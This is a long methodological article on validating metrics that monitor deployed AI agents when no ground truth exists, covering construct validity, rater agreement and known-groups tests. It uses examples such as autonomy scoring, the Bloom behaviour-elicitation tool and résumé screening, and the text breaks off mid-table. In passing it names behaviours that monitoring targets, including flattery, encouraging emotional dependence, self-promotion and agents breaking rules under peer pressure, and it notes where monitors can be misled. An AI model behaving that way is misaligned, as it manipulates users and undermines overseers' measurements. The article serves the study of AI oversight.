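# Validating monitoring metrics for deployed AI behaviour when no ground truth exists

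## Why deployed AI behaviour often cannot be checked against the truth

Companies that run AI systems, and researchers who study them, monitor how the systems behave by computing numbers from records of their use. Much of this monitoring now concerns agents, which are language models with tools that let them run code, send messages or place orders as well as write text. An agent's record can run to thousands of steps, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of this material. A monitoring metric summarises it as a number, such as the share of sessions that succeeded or a measure of how independently agents worked. Validating the metric means finding out whether that number supports the conclusions people draw from it.

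Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains a typical case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a program) from its customers' traffic. Claude then read each call with its context and scored its autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to operate independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls, and the average score was 7.7 for cryptocurrency trading and between 3 and 4 for small jobs such as restaurant reservations.

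Autonomy is the construct here, meaning the property we want to measure but cannot observe directly. Anthropic says it uses the term informally, to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. The metric is the rule that turns the record into a number, which here consists of the prompt, the model that answers it and the averaging. Ground truth would be a trusted record of how autonomous the agent really was in each case, which someone could use to check the scores. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same case agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a specified interpretation of the scores for a specified use.

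A metric can easily change when the construct it is meant to measure has not. Anthropic tracked turn length, which is how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Some of that rise probably reflects growing autonomy, but turn length also depends on the model's speed and the difficulty of the task. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, which shortens the turn without making the agent any less independent, and users who bring harder tasks lengthen it. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for this reason. Nobody has the ground truth needed to work out how much of the rise came from autonomy.

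### Unobservable, too costly, or only partly known

Some AI behaviour cannot be checked because the relevant facts are never recorded. Suppose an agent posts an inflammatory message, and a researcher wants to know whether it acted on hidden instructions from its owner. The agent could have produced the same post with or without instructions, and for one social network of AI agents there is a proof sketch that the posts cannot show which happened. The owner knows, but nothing the researcher can collect contains the answer. Anthropic has a similar problem with its own customers. It cannot tell whether the trades that Claude orders go through, and an agent that looks unsupervised from its tool calls may have a person checking its output later. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of when model judges can replace human annotators, reports that these judges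 fail where the truth never appears in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of a run. Reading the same trajectory more carefully would not supply the missing information.

Abstract constructs also lack directly observable, universally agreed labels, a difficulty that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) put at the centre of their account in *Position*. Someone who knew everything about a session could still disagree with a colleague over whether an agent that stops to ask a question is showing less autonomy or more.

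In other cases people could establish the truth, but doing so would take too long. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* reports that automatic checkers mislabel outcomes on live websites, so the makers of agent benchmarks fall back on experts who read whole trajectories, which takes minutes for each one. At one minute per call, Anthropic's sample of tool calls would take one reader more than 16,000 hours, and some coding sessions may be too long for people to label.

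Finally, the truth may come late, or for only some cases. For its *Economic Index report* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate autonomy from 1 to 5 on transcripts. It checked its new classifiers for consumer chats against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of transcripts whose users had sent feedback and so had given permission for someone to read them. For business traffic, it used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic concedes that neither set fully represents real use and claims only "directional accuracy" for the results. People who send feedback may do so after sessions that went unusually well or badly. Delay is more familiar in other industries. For example, US crash reports on automated cars, which *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines, may be incomplete or unverified when a company first files them.

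These obstacles call for different responses. If the problem is cost, labelling a random sample will solve much of it. If the truth is available for only some cases, the tester has to ask whether those cases resemble the rest. If the fact is never recorded, neither approach helps, and the evidence for the metric has to come from another source.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

The usual substitute for ground truth is a second rater. *ClawTrack* (2026), a system for evaluating agents from the traces of their work, follows the practice with some care. Annotators with at least three years' experience in their fields scored 50 turns on four dimensions, and a model judge scored the same turns. Across the resulting 200 pairs of scores the correlation was 0.912 and Cohen's kappa was 0.851. Kappa is a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

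kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each label a random 90% of sessions "supervised" will agree on 82% of sessions by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 0.851 is high.

*ClawTrack* presents this comparison as human validation of its judge. The figures show that the experts and the model applied the scoring scheme in much the same way. But both used the same rubrics, so any fault in a rubric would affect both sets of scores without reducing their agreement. Missing information can have the same effect. On the autonomy metric, two raters could agree perfectly that a tool call scores an 8 and both be wrong, because neither can see that a person reviews the agent's output downstream.

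Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes the same point about benchmarks in which a language model plays the user. If the simulated users are unlike real ones, a panel of judges can agree completely on scores that the simulation has already distorted. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts methods for verifying model reasoning into levels. Once the sorting rules were explicit, independent model raters agreed with one another at a kappa of roughly 0.77 to 0.84, but a model rater and the paper's author reached only about 0.43 to 0.55. The author's judgement is not ground truth either, so the paper treats agreement among models as a sign that others can reproduce the procedure and leaves its validity for independent human raters to test.

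Reliability still matters, because a metric cannot track anything closely if its raters contradict each other. Yet 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Agreement is stronger evidence when the second rater has better access to the facts than the first. An agent's owner, who knows what instructions it had, would be a far more informative rater than a second model reading the same log.

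### Validation without a criterion

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s. They usually validated a test against a criterion, an outside standard such as later job performance, but many personality tests had no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine an investigator who wants to know whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating of that trait as the criterion. Suppose the psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no obviously better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the psychiatrist's rating should not be treated as the standard for judging the test. If the two correlate, the sensible conclusion is that both reflect some common factor. Similarly,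 when a human's rating of an agent's autonomy is compared with a model's, there is often no clear reason to treat the human's rating as the standard.

Cronbach and Meehl's answer was construct validation, which they held investigators must undertake whenever they accept no criterion as entirely adequate. The investigator starts with a theory, however sketchy, that links the construct to things people can observe, then checks the theory's predictions about the scores. In their illustration, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and they fall in the expected order across four groups of people with different diagnoses. They show almost no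 relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result is conclusive, and in Cronbach and Meehl's view, investigators adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor trial of either. An investigator who revises the theory to fit the result has to test the revision on fresh data, since otherwise any metric could be defended against any finding. Flawed criteria can still be useful at the start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and later trusted them over their own sense of heat because the readings were more consistent and fitted into better physics. Human ratings of agent autonomy might similarly serve as a temporary criterion.

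Wallach and colleagues apply this tradition to generative AI, and regard evaluating it as a problem of social-science measurement, like measuring ideology or democracy. They distinguish the loose background concept, an explicit definition that ties it to observable signs, the instrument that does the measuring, and the measurements. In their view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Anthropic's autonomy score is open to this criticism. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, which may capture considerations that no one had thought to list. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores are therefore better for comparing actions than as absolute values. Under Wallach and colleagues' framework, the lack of criteria also makes it hard to tell, if a prediction fails, whether the definition of autonomy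 or the rating was at fault. Wallach and colleagues also argue that checking a metric against a labelled dataset is not enough, because this covers only one narrow kind of validity and even widely used labels may never have been validated.

### What exactly is valid

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same autonomy scores may support the inference that trading agents work more independently than booking agents without supporting the inference that nobody supervises an agent with a score of 8. The scores also do not describe the typical deployment, because Anthropic sampled individual tool calls. A coding agent that edits files hundreds of times therefore weighs far more in the averages than an agent that finishes its job in two steps. An average over calls describes the volume of agent activity, and treating it as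 an average over deployments is unsupported even when the number is correct.

Lin and colleagues document this kind of slippage in automated driving. California long required companies testing automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, meaning the times a human took over driving from the automated system. Even accurate counts cannot rank the companies, because each chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions. A low rate may reflect a good system or easy roads. Federal crash reports omit the miles driven, so a large fleet looks worse than a small one simply because of its size. A study of 7.14 million miles by the robotaxi company Waymo did supply that denominator, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on matching geography and driving conditions. Lin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the claim first and then ask what data would support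 it. They argue from one industry, present no new measurements, and leave open how well their argument applies to other industries. The weighting of Anthropic's tool calls suggests that at least their point about denominators applies to agents.

Evidence for a stated inference comes in several kinds:

- Content: the metric covers the whole construct, including the parts that are hard to score.
- Convergent: scores resemble those from validated measures of the same or a similar construct.
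- Discriminant: scores do not simply follow some other property, such as the length of a session.
- Predictive: scores forecast events outside the metric that theory connects with the construct.
- Group differences: scores differ between groups that ought to differ, which is what a known-groups test checks.

Some kinds of evidence that a metric is valid are hard to obtain for deployed agents. Convergent evidence requires another validated measure, which is seldom available. Predictive evidence requires an outcome, which may arrive late or never. Comparing groups requires only a recorded fact that divides the cases, such as model version or account age, and a reason, independent of the scores, to expect the groups to differ. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* found an average autonomy of about 3.5 out of 5 both for requests to develop software and for requests to help manage everyday life.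 Users may have given Claude equal latitude in both, or the metric may have missed a real difference. The averages are not evidence for either explanation unless someone had a reason, before seeing them, to expect a difference.

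## How a known-groups test works and what it assumes

A known-groups test takes groups of cases that probably differ on the construct and checks whether the metric's scores differ in the predicted direction. Strokengine's *Known groups method*, a reference entry on clinical tests, gives the example that people known not to be depressed should score lower on a depression scale than people known to be depressed. The groups can also differ in degree, such as people with mild and severe depression.

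The same idea works for an AI system. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, and users can either approve each action before the agent takes it or let the agent run unattended. Unattended sessions should show more autonomy on average. If the company's autonomy metric gives both kinds of session the same average score, something is wrong with the metric or the expectation. The company can sort the sessions using its settings log, without anyone having to judge transcripts.

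Psychologists used such comparisons before they had a general theory of them. Cronbach and Meehl cite Thurstone and Chave, who validated a scale of attitude toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Churchgoing was not the criterion, because the scale was meant to measure attitude, and people may attend to please their families or stay at home despite believing. But Cronbach and Meehl thought that equal scores for the two groups would have seriously challenged the scale.

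They expected only a coarse match between scores and groups, and regarded a very close match as a bad sign. For example, children's performance on intelligence-test items improves with age, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, since it would measure little besides age. The scores of the coding agent's two groups should overlap too, because some users approve every action without reading it and some unattended agents do only what their instructions spell out. A metric that separated the groups almost perfectly would probably be responding to the approval requests in the transcript, and so would only identify the setting, which the company could look up directly.

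### A scale of love toward AI

Researchers still use the method, sometimes loosely. In *Measuring Love Toward AI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a 24-item questionnaire about romantic love for AI systems, with four items for each of six styles of love. To help validate it, they compared 112 people who had experience of an AI lover with 199 who had none. The t value below is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

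| Style of love | Group with the higher average | t |
|---|---|---|
| Ludus (playful) | No experience | 7.84 |
| Storge (friendship-based) | Experience | 6.77 |
| Agape (selfless) | Experience | 5.91 |
| Eros (here, attraction to the AI's appearance) | Experience | 2.44 |
| Mania (possessive) | No experience | 2.22 |
| Pragma (practical) | No significant difference | 1.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the scale distinguishes people with different levels of experience and that this supports its known-group validity. There are too many differences to put down to chance, which would produce fewer than one difference in six comparisons on average. But they had said only that a good scale should distinguish the groups, not which group should score higher on which style. The higher possessiveness among people without experience therefore counted in the scale's favour, as lower possessiveness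 would have.

The researchers were stricter elsewhere in the same study. Before correlating the scale with measures such as trust in AI, they predicted a positive relation for every style except the playful one. Possessiveness generally went with greater willingness to have a relationship with an AI in that sample, so it is a little surprising that people who had never had such a relationship scored higher on possessiveness. There may be a good explanation, but without a prediction nobody can say whether this result supports the scale or counts against it.

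The two groups may also have been answering different questions. In the first of the study's three samples, Li and colleagues told people without experience to imagine a relationship with an AI. If they gave the same instruction in the sample they used for the group comparison, the large difference in playfulness could reflect people's attitudes, or it could arise because one group was remembering a relationship while the other was imagining one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the reasons for the pattern from their study.

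### What a gap between groups consists of

A simple model shows why a gap can have more than one source. Suppose each case's score is

score = a + λ × construct + γ × group + noise

Here a is a constant, and λ (lambda) is the number of points the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The group variable is 1 for unattended sessions and 0 for supervised ones. The coefficient γ (gamma) is how many points higher an unattended session scores than a supervised one with the same real autonomy, on average. The noise averages zero in both groups.

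If the groups' average autonomy differs by Δ (delta), then subtracting one group's average score from the other's removes the constant and, in a large sample, nearly all the noise:

observed gap = λΔ + γ

If the groups differ by one unit of autonomy (Δ = 1), a metric with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 produces a gap of λΔ + γ = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, most of which comes from autonomy. A metric with λ = 0 and γ = 0.6 produces the same gap without responding to autonomy at all. This second metric could be a model judge that gives higher scores to longer transcripts, if users who leave the agent unattended also give it longer jobs. One gap therefore cannot show that a metric tracks its construct. Collecting more sessions would estimate the 0.6 more precisely but would not show how it divides between λΔ and γ.

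Even if testers knew that γ was zero, they could not work out the metric's sensitivity from the gap alone. A gap of 0.6 could come from λ = 0.6 and Δ = 1, or from λ = 0.2 and Δ = 3. To tell these cases apart, testers would need to know how much the groups really differ, and they would have less need for the metric if they already knew that.

Cronbach and Meehl similarly thought that investigators could rarely estimate how much of a test's variation the construct accounts for, and could hope only for upper and lower bounds. In their example, a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the investigator does not count as part of creativity. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a somewhat relevant laboratory task, squaring that gives 36% as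 a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity.

### What the test assumes

The groups have to differ on the construct, and the tester has to know the direction of the difference without using the metric. If Δ is zero, even a good metric shows no gap, and any gap that appears comes from γ or noise. If the tester hasn't predicted a direction, a gap either way counts as a pass, so a worthless metric can pass more easily. If the tester learned the direction from the metric's scores, the test is circular.

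The expected direction also depends on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Similarly, people who disagree about whether an agent shows less autonomy when it stops to ask a question would disagree about whether agents that ask many questions should score lower than agents that ask few. They need to settle the definition before they look at the scores.

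Group membership must also affect the score only through the construct. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance: cases with the same value of the construct get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they are in. In symbols,

P(score | construct, group) = P(score | construct)

In the model above, this requires γ to be zero, and λ and the spread of the noise to be the same in both groups. A difference in λ alone can reverse the order of the groups. Suppose γ is zero and autonomy averages 4 in supervised sessions and 5 in unattended ones. If λ is 0.5 for supervised sessions but 0.3 for unattended ones, perhaps because a judge finds it harder to recognise autonomy when there are few human messages, the average scores are 2.0 and 1.5 points above the constant. The unattended sessions score lower even though they are more autonomous and higher scores go with greater autonomy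 within each group.

Psychologists often test questionnaires for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to each group's answers. They check whether each item is related to the construct equally strongly in both groups, and whether people at the same level of the construct give the same average answer regardless of group. This requires several items, so it can't be done with a metric that produces only one number per session. Even with several items the test can fail, because if group membership raised every item in proportion to its sensitivity to the construct, the result would look exactly like a real difference in the construct.

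Researchers disagree about how much weight these tests deserve. Critics argue that constructs on which groups differ a lot do unfairly badly on them, because scores in a group with an extreme average cluster near the end of the scale, which weakens their correlations. They prefer to check whether the scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. Defenders reply that such relations are hard to interpret unless the scores are comparable across groups. Both concerns apply to known-groups tests, since a tester who wants a clear difference will tend to pick extreme groups.

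The labels have to come from evidence that the metric does not use. If someone sorted the sessions by reading the transcripts that the metric scores, the labels and scores could agree because both depend on the same features of the text. This fault is known as criterion contamination.

The labels need not be perfect, but errors make the gap smaller. If a fifth of the sessions in each group belong in the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the expected gap between the groups' average scores shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what correct labels would give. The gap keeps the same direction, which may be enough for a known-groups test of a construct. But Jewsbury and Bowden (2014) point out that the usual known-group method for estimating how often a diagnostic test is right needs a perfect external criterion. They describe an alternative, mixed group validation, which does not need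 one but always has a wider margin of error.

Finally, the system under study must not determine who belongs to which group. If an agent constantly interrupts its users, some may switch approval off because of the interruptions, and the unattended group would then include them.

### How much a pass is worth

A pass should change someone's mind only if valid metrics pass more often than invalid ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

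odds of validity after a pass = odds before × (chance that a valid metric passes / chance that an invalid metric passes)

Suppose a tester thinks a metric is as likely to be valid as not. The metric then passes a two-group test that valid metrics pass 90% of the time and invalid ones 60% of the time. A metric that scored at random would get the direction right half the time, and the rate for invalid metrics is higher because groups of users tend to differ in many ways, some of which will push an invalid metric in the predicted direction. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the metric is valid rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60.

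Passing a known-groups test is stronger evidence of validity when the predicted result is less likely to occur by chance. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, the anxiety test gave its highest average to patients with anxiety states, followed by patients with reactive depression, people with no diagnosis and people with psychopathic personalities. Four groups can come in 24 different orders, so a metric that ordered them at random would match a predicted order once in 24 tries on average. If valid metrics match it 80% of the time, they are 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 times as likely to match as random ones, and a match raises the probability that the metric is valid from 0.50 to about 0.95.

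That result depends on invalid metrics ordering the groups at random, which real ones often don't do. Suppose the coding agent has four levels of supervision, from approval of every action to no approval at all. If sessions also get longer as supervision gets lighter, a metric that tracks only length will often put the four groups in the predicted order. If such metrics pass 60% of the time, a correct order raises the probability that the metric is valid to only 0.57, which is lower than with the two-group test.

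| Test | Valid metrics that pass | Invalid metrics that pass | Probability of validity after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, predicted direction | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Four groups in order, invalid metric is random | 80% | 4% | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Four groups in order, invalid metric tracks length | 80% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |

All of these figures start from even odds, which may be generous. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Metrics for AI agents are much newer, and there is no obvious reason to expect a better record from them. If the starting probability is 0.20 instead, passing the two-group test raises it to 0.27, and passing the four-group test with a random alternative raises it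 to 0.83.

Testers can also use several pairs of groups. If each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, it takes seven or eight independent passes to match the ratio of 19.2. Eight pairs that all differ in session length provide little more evidence than one pair, so it helps to choose pairs that have almost nothing in common except a difference in the construct.

Cronbach and Meehl's best example of this is a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The scale was developed on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates judged them least responsible. High scores also predicted dropping out of school. It is hard to think of a nuisance like session length that hunters and actors would share. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician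 familiar with the questionnaire would readily have guessed all these results. Predictions written down beforehand would be stronger evidence, since many results seem easy to guess once they are known.

The calculation also simplifies validity by treating it as yes or no. Cronbach and Meehl thought that investigators should go beyond rejecting the hypothesis of no difference and state as definitely as they can how valid a test is. Two metrics could both have λ above zero and show a gap of 0.6, even if one gap came mostly from autonomy and the other mostly from session length.

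### Why a failed test is ambiguous too

Failing an easy test looks more informative than passing it. In the two-group example, only 10% of valid metrics fail, against 40% of invalid ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a metric is valid from 0.50 to 0.20. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's remark that a difference between the groups was the least one could ask of the church scale, and that finding no difference would have been serious.

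But the figure of 10% assumes that the groups differ. The gap is λΔ + γ, and it can be close to zero because the metric does not respond to the construct (λ = 0), because the groups do not differ (Δ = 0), or because group membership itself shifts the score in the opposite direction (γ offsets λΔ). With λ = 0.5, Δ = 1 and γ = −0.5, a working metric shows no gap. This could happen if a judge gave lower scores to transcripts with few human messages because they contained less evidence. In a small sample, noise can also hide a real gap.

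A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against the metric when the tester doubts that the groups differ as assumed. Suppose the tester is only 70% sure that unattended sessions involve more autonomy. If they do not, the tester expects a valid metric to pass no more often than an invalid one. A valid metric's chance of passing then falls from 90% to 81%. A failure now lowers the probability of validity only to about 0.32, and it should also make the tester less confident about the groups. However, Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct after repeated negative results, so testers cannot blame the groups indefinitely.

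*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends distinguishing the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test. For the coding agent, the theory is that users who switch off approval give the agent more independence. The company could first check this separately, for instance by asking a sample of users how closely they follow the agent's work. If the answers confirmed the theory, a failed known-groups test would count more heavily against the metric.

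### Whether group differences can show a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of the tradition behind known-groups tests. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, not how the attribute relates to other attributes. A known-groups test appears to do what they advise against, since it compares scores with another feature of the cases, such as an approval setting.

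One reply is that someone can accept the causal definition in full and still run known-groups tests, because validity is different from validation. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) draws this distinction, which corresponds roughly to the difference between a belief being true and someone being justified in holding it. The causal definition concerns what makes a metric valid, whereas a known-groups test provides evidence about whether it is. If autonomy causes the scores, and unattended sessions involve more of it, a gap in scores between attended and unattended sessions should appear unless something masks it. Finding that gap is evidence that autonomy causes the scores, to the extent that the gap would have been unlikely otherwise.

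This reply seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose that users who take on hard tasks both give the agent more freedom and write longer prompts, and that the metric responds only to prompt length. Scores would then correlate with autonomy, even within each group, although autonomy caused none of the variation in them. This metric would pass a known-groups test, and might pass a second one on other users of the same product. If the company later introduced a template that made every prompt the same length, the metric would stop working. Borsboom and colleagues would say it was never valid, but Larroulet Philippi observes that most philosophers do not put causation above correlation when judging validity. Some accept that measures of happiness may be valid measures of well-being, although they think the two merely share a cause.

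Studying how the scores are produced helps to detect such cases. In psychological testing, Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the test, because a low mathematics score means something different if students often misread the questions. Psychologists cannot retest the same person with only their anxiety changed, but testers of AI metrics can change one thing in a transcript and have the judge score it again. For example, lengthening the prompt without changing what the agent did would reveal the problem with the metric in the last example.

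It is also unclear how much causation the causal definition requires. Larroulet Philippi considers a strict reading, on which all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, change the scores. Even the best intelligence test would fail, because it has a limited number of questions and because motivation and mood affect the results. On a loose reading, some variations in the attribute need only cause some variations in the scores. This is too permissive, because a measure of any remote effect then counts as a measure of its cause. If autonomy lengthens an agent's turns, and longer turns raise the customer's bill, the bill counts as a valid measure of autonomy. In the model, the strict reading rules out noise as well as γ, while a λ of 0.01 is enough for the loose one.

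Larroulet Philippi concludes that judging a measure's validity requires referring to the purpose of the research. Validity also depends on the setting. A mercury thermometer stops working below mercury's freezing point, and researchers do not assume that a scale validated in France will work in Chile. Similarly, a known-groups test on coding sessions provides little evidence about whether the metric works for customer service.

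Borsboom and colleagues' other condition, that the attribute must exist, is harder to check. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, applies their definition to measuring devices in general. For some devices, there is good evidence that the attribute exists and causes the readings. For others, the attribute exists but it is unclear whether it causes the readings, and in some fields it is unclear whether the attribute exists at all. An agent's autonomy could belong in this last category. The word may cover several loosely related things, such as how long an agent works without a person, how many decisions it makes and whether anyone checks the result. Unattended sessions could differ from supervised ones in all of these ways, so a metric could clearly separate the two groups even if no single property called autonomy caused the difference.

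## Choosing the groups

A team that monitors an AI system can find groups in its logs or build its own. Found groups are real sessions that already differ in some recorded fact, such as the customer's plan or the model version. To build groups, the team produces the cases itself, for example by telling one copy of an agent to ask before every step and another never to ask.

Each method leaves a different part of the gap uncertain. The gap is λΔ + γ, where λ is the metric's sensitivity, Δ is the real difference between the groups, and γ is the direct effect of group membership. With found groups, λ is the sensitivity the team cares about, because it applies to real sessions. But the team only assumes that Δ has the expected sign, and γ can include the effects of everything else that differs between the groups. With constructed groups, the team can usually set the sign of Δ and keep γ small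 by holding most other things constant, but it learns λ only for staged behaviour. A judge model might easily recognise autonomy in an agent that announces it will proceed without asking, but miss it in one that gradually stops consulting its user over a long session.

### Groups already in the logs

The customer's plan is the easiest label to get, because the billing system records it, but it is usually a poor choice for an autonomy metric. The team would have to argue that enterprise customers employ more experienced engineers, that experienced engineers supervise agents less, and that less supervision means more independent work. If each of these claims independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

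Groups chosen by product surface, the place where people use the system, often need a shorter argument for why they should differ. When a scheduler starts a coding agent at three in the morning, probably nobody is at the keyboard, whereas a chat session has a person who replies. However, a scheduled job may open with a machine-written prompt and contain no conversation, so a judge could separate the groups by transcript format. Comparing scheduled and attended sessions from the same customers removes differences between customers, but not differences in format or in the jobs they schedule.

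Task-type labels may not be independent of the metric, because teams often get them from a classifier that reads the same transcripts. The wide gap that Anthropic found between cryptocurrency trading and restaurant reservations does not come from an independent known-groups test, because the content of the tool calls determined both the groups and the scores. A category that the customer chose when opening a support ticket would be safer. Grouping users by experience is also risky, because the product itself influences who stays long enough to become experienced.

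Model version is an exact label with a known date, and it works well when the team has independent evidence that the versions differ. If a new model fixes more bugs on tasks with automatic tests, a metric of session success should probably rise after the release. The case is weaker for autonomy, because Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If new models alone made the agent more independent, turn length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread a jump over a week, and slow adoption could spread it further. Still, the smooth rise gives a team little reason to predict that sessions on a newer model will show more autonomy.

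A judge may also score two versions differently because the newer model writes shorter explanations or sounds more confident, or because customers who switch early have harder tasks. The company can remove the differences in customers and tasks by serving both versions in the same week and assigning them at random, but the differences in writing style will remain.

### Groups made by instruction

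*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates tests for a behaviour the researcher specifies. One model reads a description of the behaviour and writes scenarios that might elicit it. A model then plays the user and simulates any tools while the target model responds. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

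The researchers had no record of how common such behaviours are, so they created groups of conversations to compare. They chose ten quirks, including flattery, encouraging emotional dependence and defending inanimate objects, and wrote a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for each. They generated 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model uninstructed, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two models for nine of the ten quirks, even without example transcripts.

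The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Because Δ was near zero, the metric's failure to separate the two models is weak evidence against it.

Nine out of ten is a good result, but the design made it easier to achieve. The researchers used the same description of each behaviour to generate the tests and to instruct the quirky model. If a description of flattery omitted a common kind, the tests and the model would probably omit it too, and the groups would still separate. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4 as the ordinary model, switching to Sonnet 3.7 when they knew Sonnet 4 had the quirk. This is sensible for making sure the groups differ, but it means the result applies to pairs chosen for their contrast.

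Instructing a model to show a behaviour also does not guarantee that it will. According to an automatic summary of one set of tests for a quirk called contextual optimism, 60% of the instructed model's conversations scored between 1 and 3, and only 24% scored between 7 and 9. Either the model often ignored its instructions or the judge missed the behaviour, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The difference between the groups can also depend on which model plays the user. On a quirk of growing ever more enthusiastic, the groups differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points when other models did. A team that changes the model playing the user should therefore repeat the test.

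### Pairs with a known right answer

Testers can be more certain about Δ if they create one case by editing another. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat a language model that screens résumés as an instrument for measuring how qualified candidates are. They collected 186 job descriptions and had models write a base résumé with exactly the qualifications each job required. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added the same number of preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. The stronger candidate in each pair has every relevant qualification that the weaker one has, plus at least one more, so nobody has to weigh different qualifications, such as a degree and three years of experience, against each other.

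The screener could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The ranges below show the share of pairs in which it chose the stronger candidate, with one figure for résumés written by Claude and one for those written by Gemini.

| Screening model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% |
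| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

If the researchers had used only the large differences, Gemma 3 12B would have looked almost as good as Claude Sonnet 4. The small differences show that Gemma is less sensitive, and they may be more typical of choices in a competitive applicant pool.

Castleman and colleagues also built pairs of equally qualified candidates, for which a valid screener should decline to choose. On software-engineering jobs, Gemma chose the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs but declined in only 37% of equal ones. A test with only unequal pairs would have missed this tendency to choose between equally qualified candidates.

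The researchers then tried real résumés from a Reddit forum. The share of correct choices fell by 0.09 on average, but the change varied between models. It fell from 0.72 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B and rose from 0.89 to 0.90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A team therefore cannot predict how a metric will do on real cases by subtracting a fixed amount from its result on constructed ones. Castleman and colleagues describe the ordering of the models as stable, which seems too strong, since Gemma dropped from second place to sixth among nine. The researchers call good performance on their test necessary but not sufficient for validity in real use.

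The same kind of editing would work for an autonomy metric. A tester could insert into a transcript one exchange in which the agent offers two options and the user picks one. This edit adds a human decision and removes none, so the autonomy score should fall, or at least not rise.

### Raising the pressure in steps

In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) built groups by varying the conditions under which agents work. Their benchmark measures four ways teams of agents fail. For each metric, they tested low, medium and high levels of a pressure that should affect the failure, with 50 tasks at each level. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. The last column gives the rank correlation between the level and the score.

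| What the metric measures | What the researchers raised | Low | Medium | High | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that break a rule | Pressure from other agents | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) |
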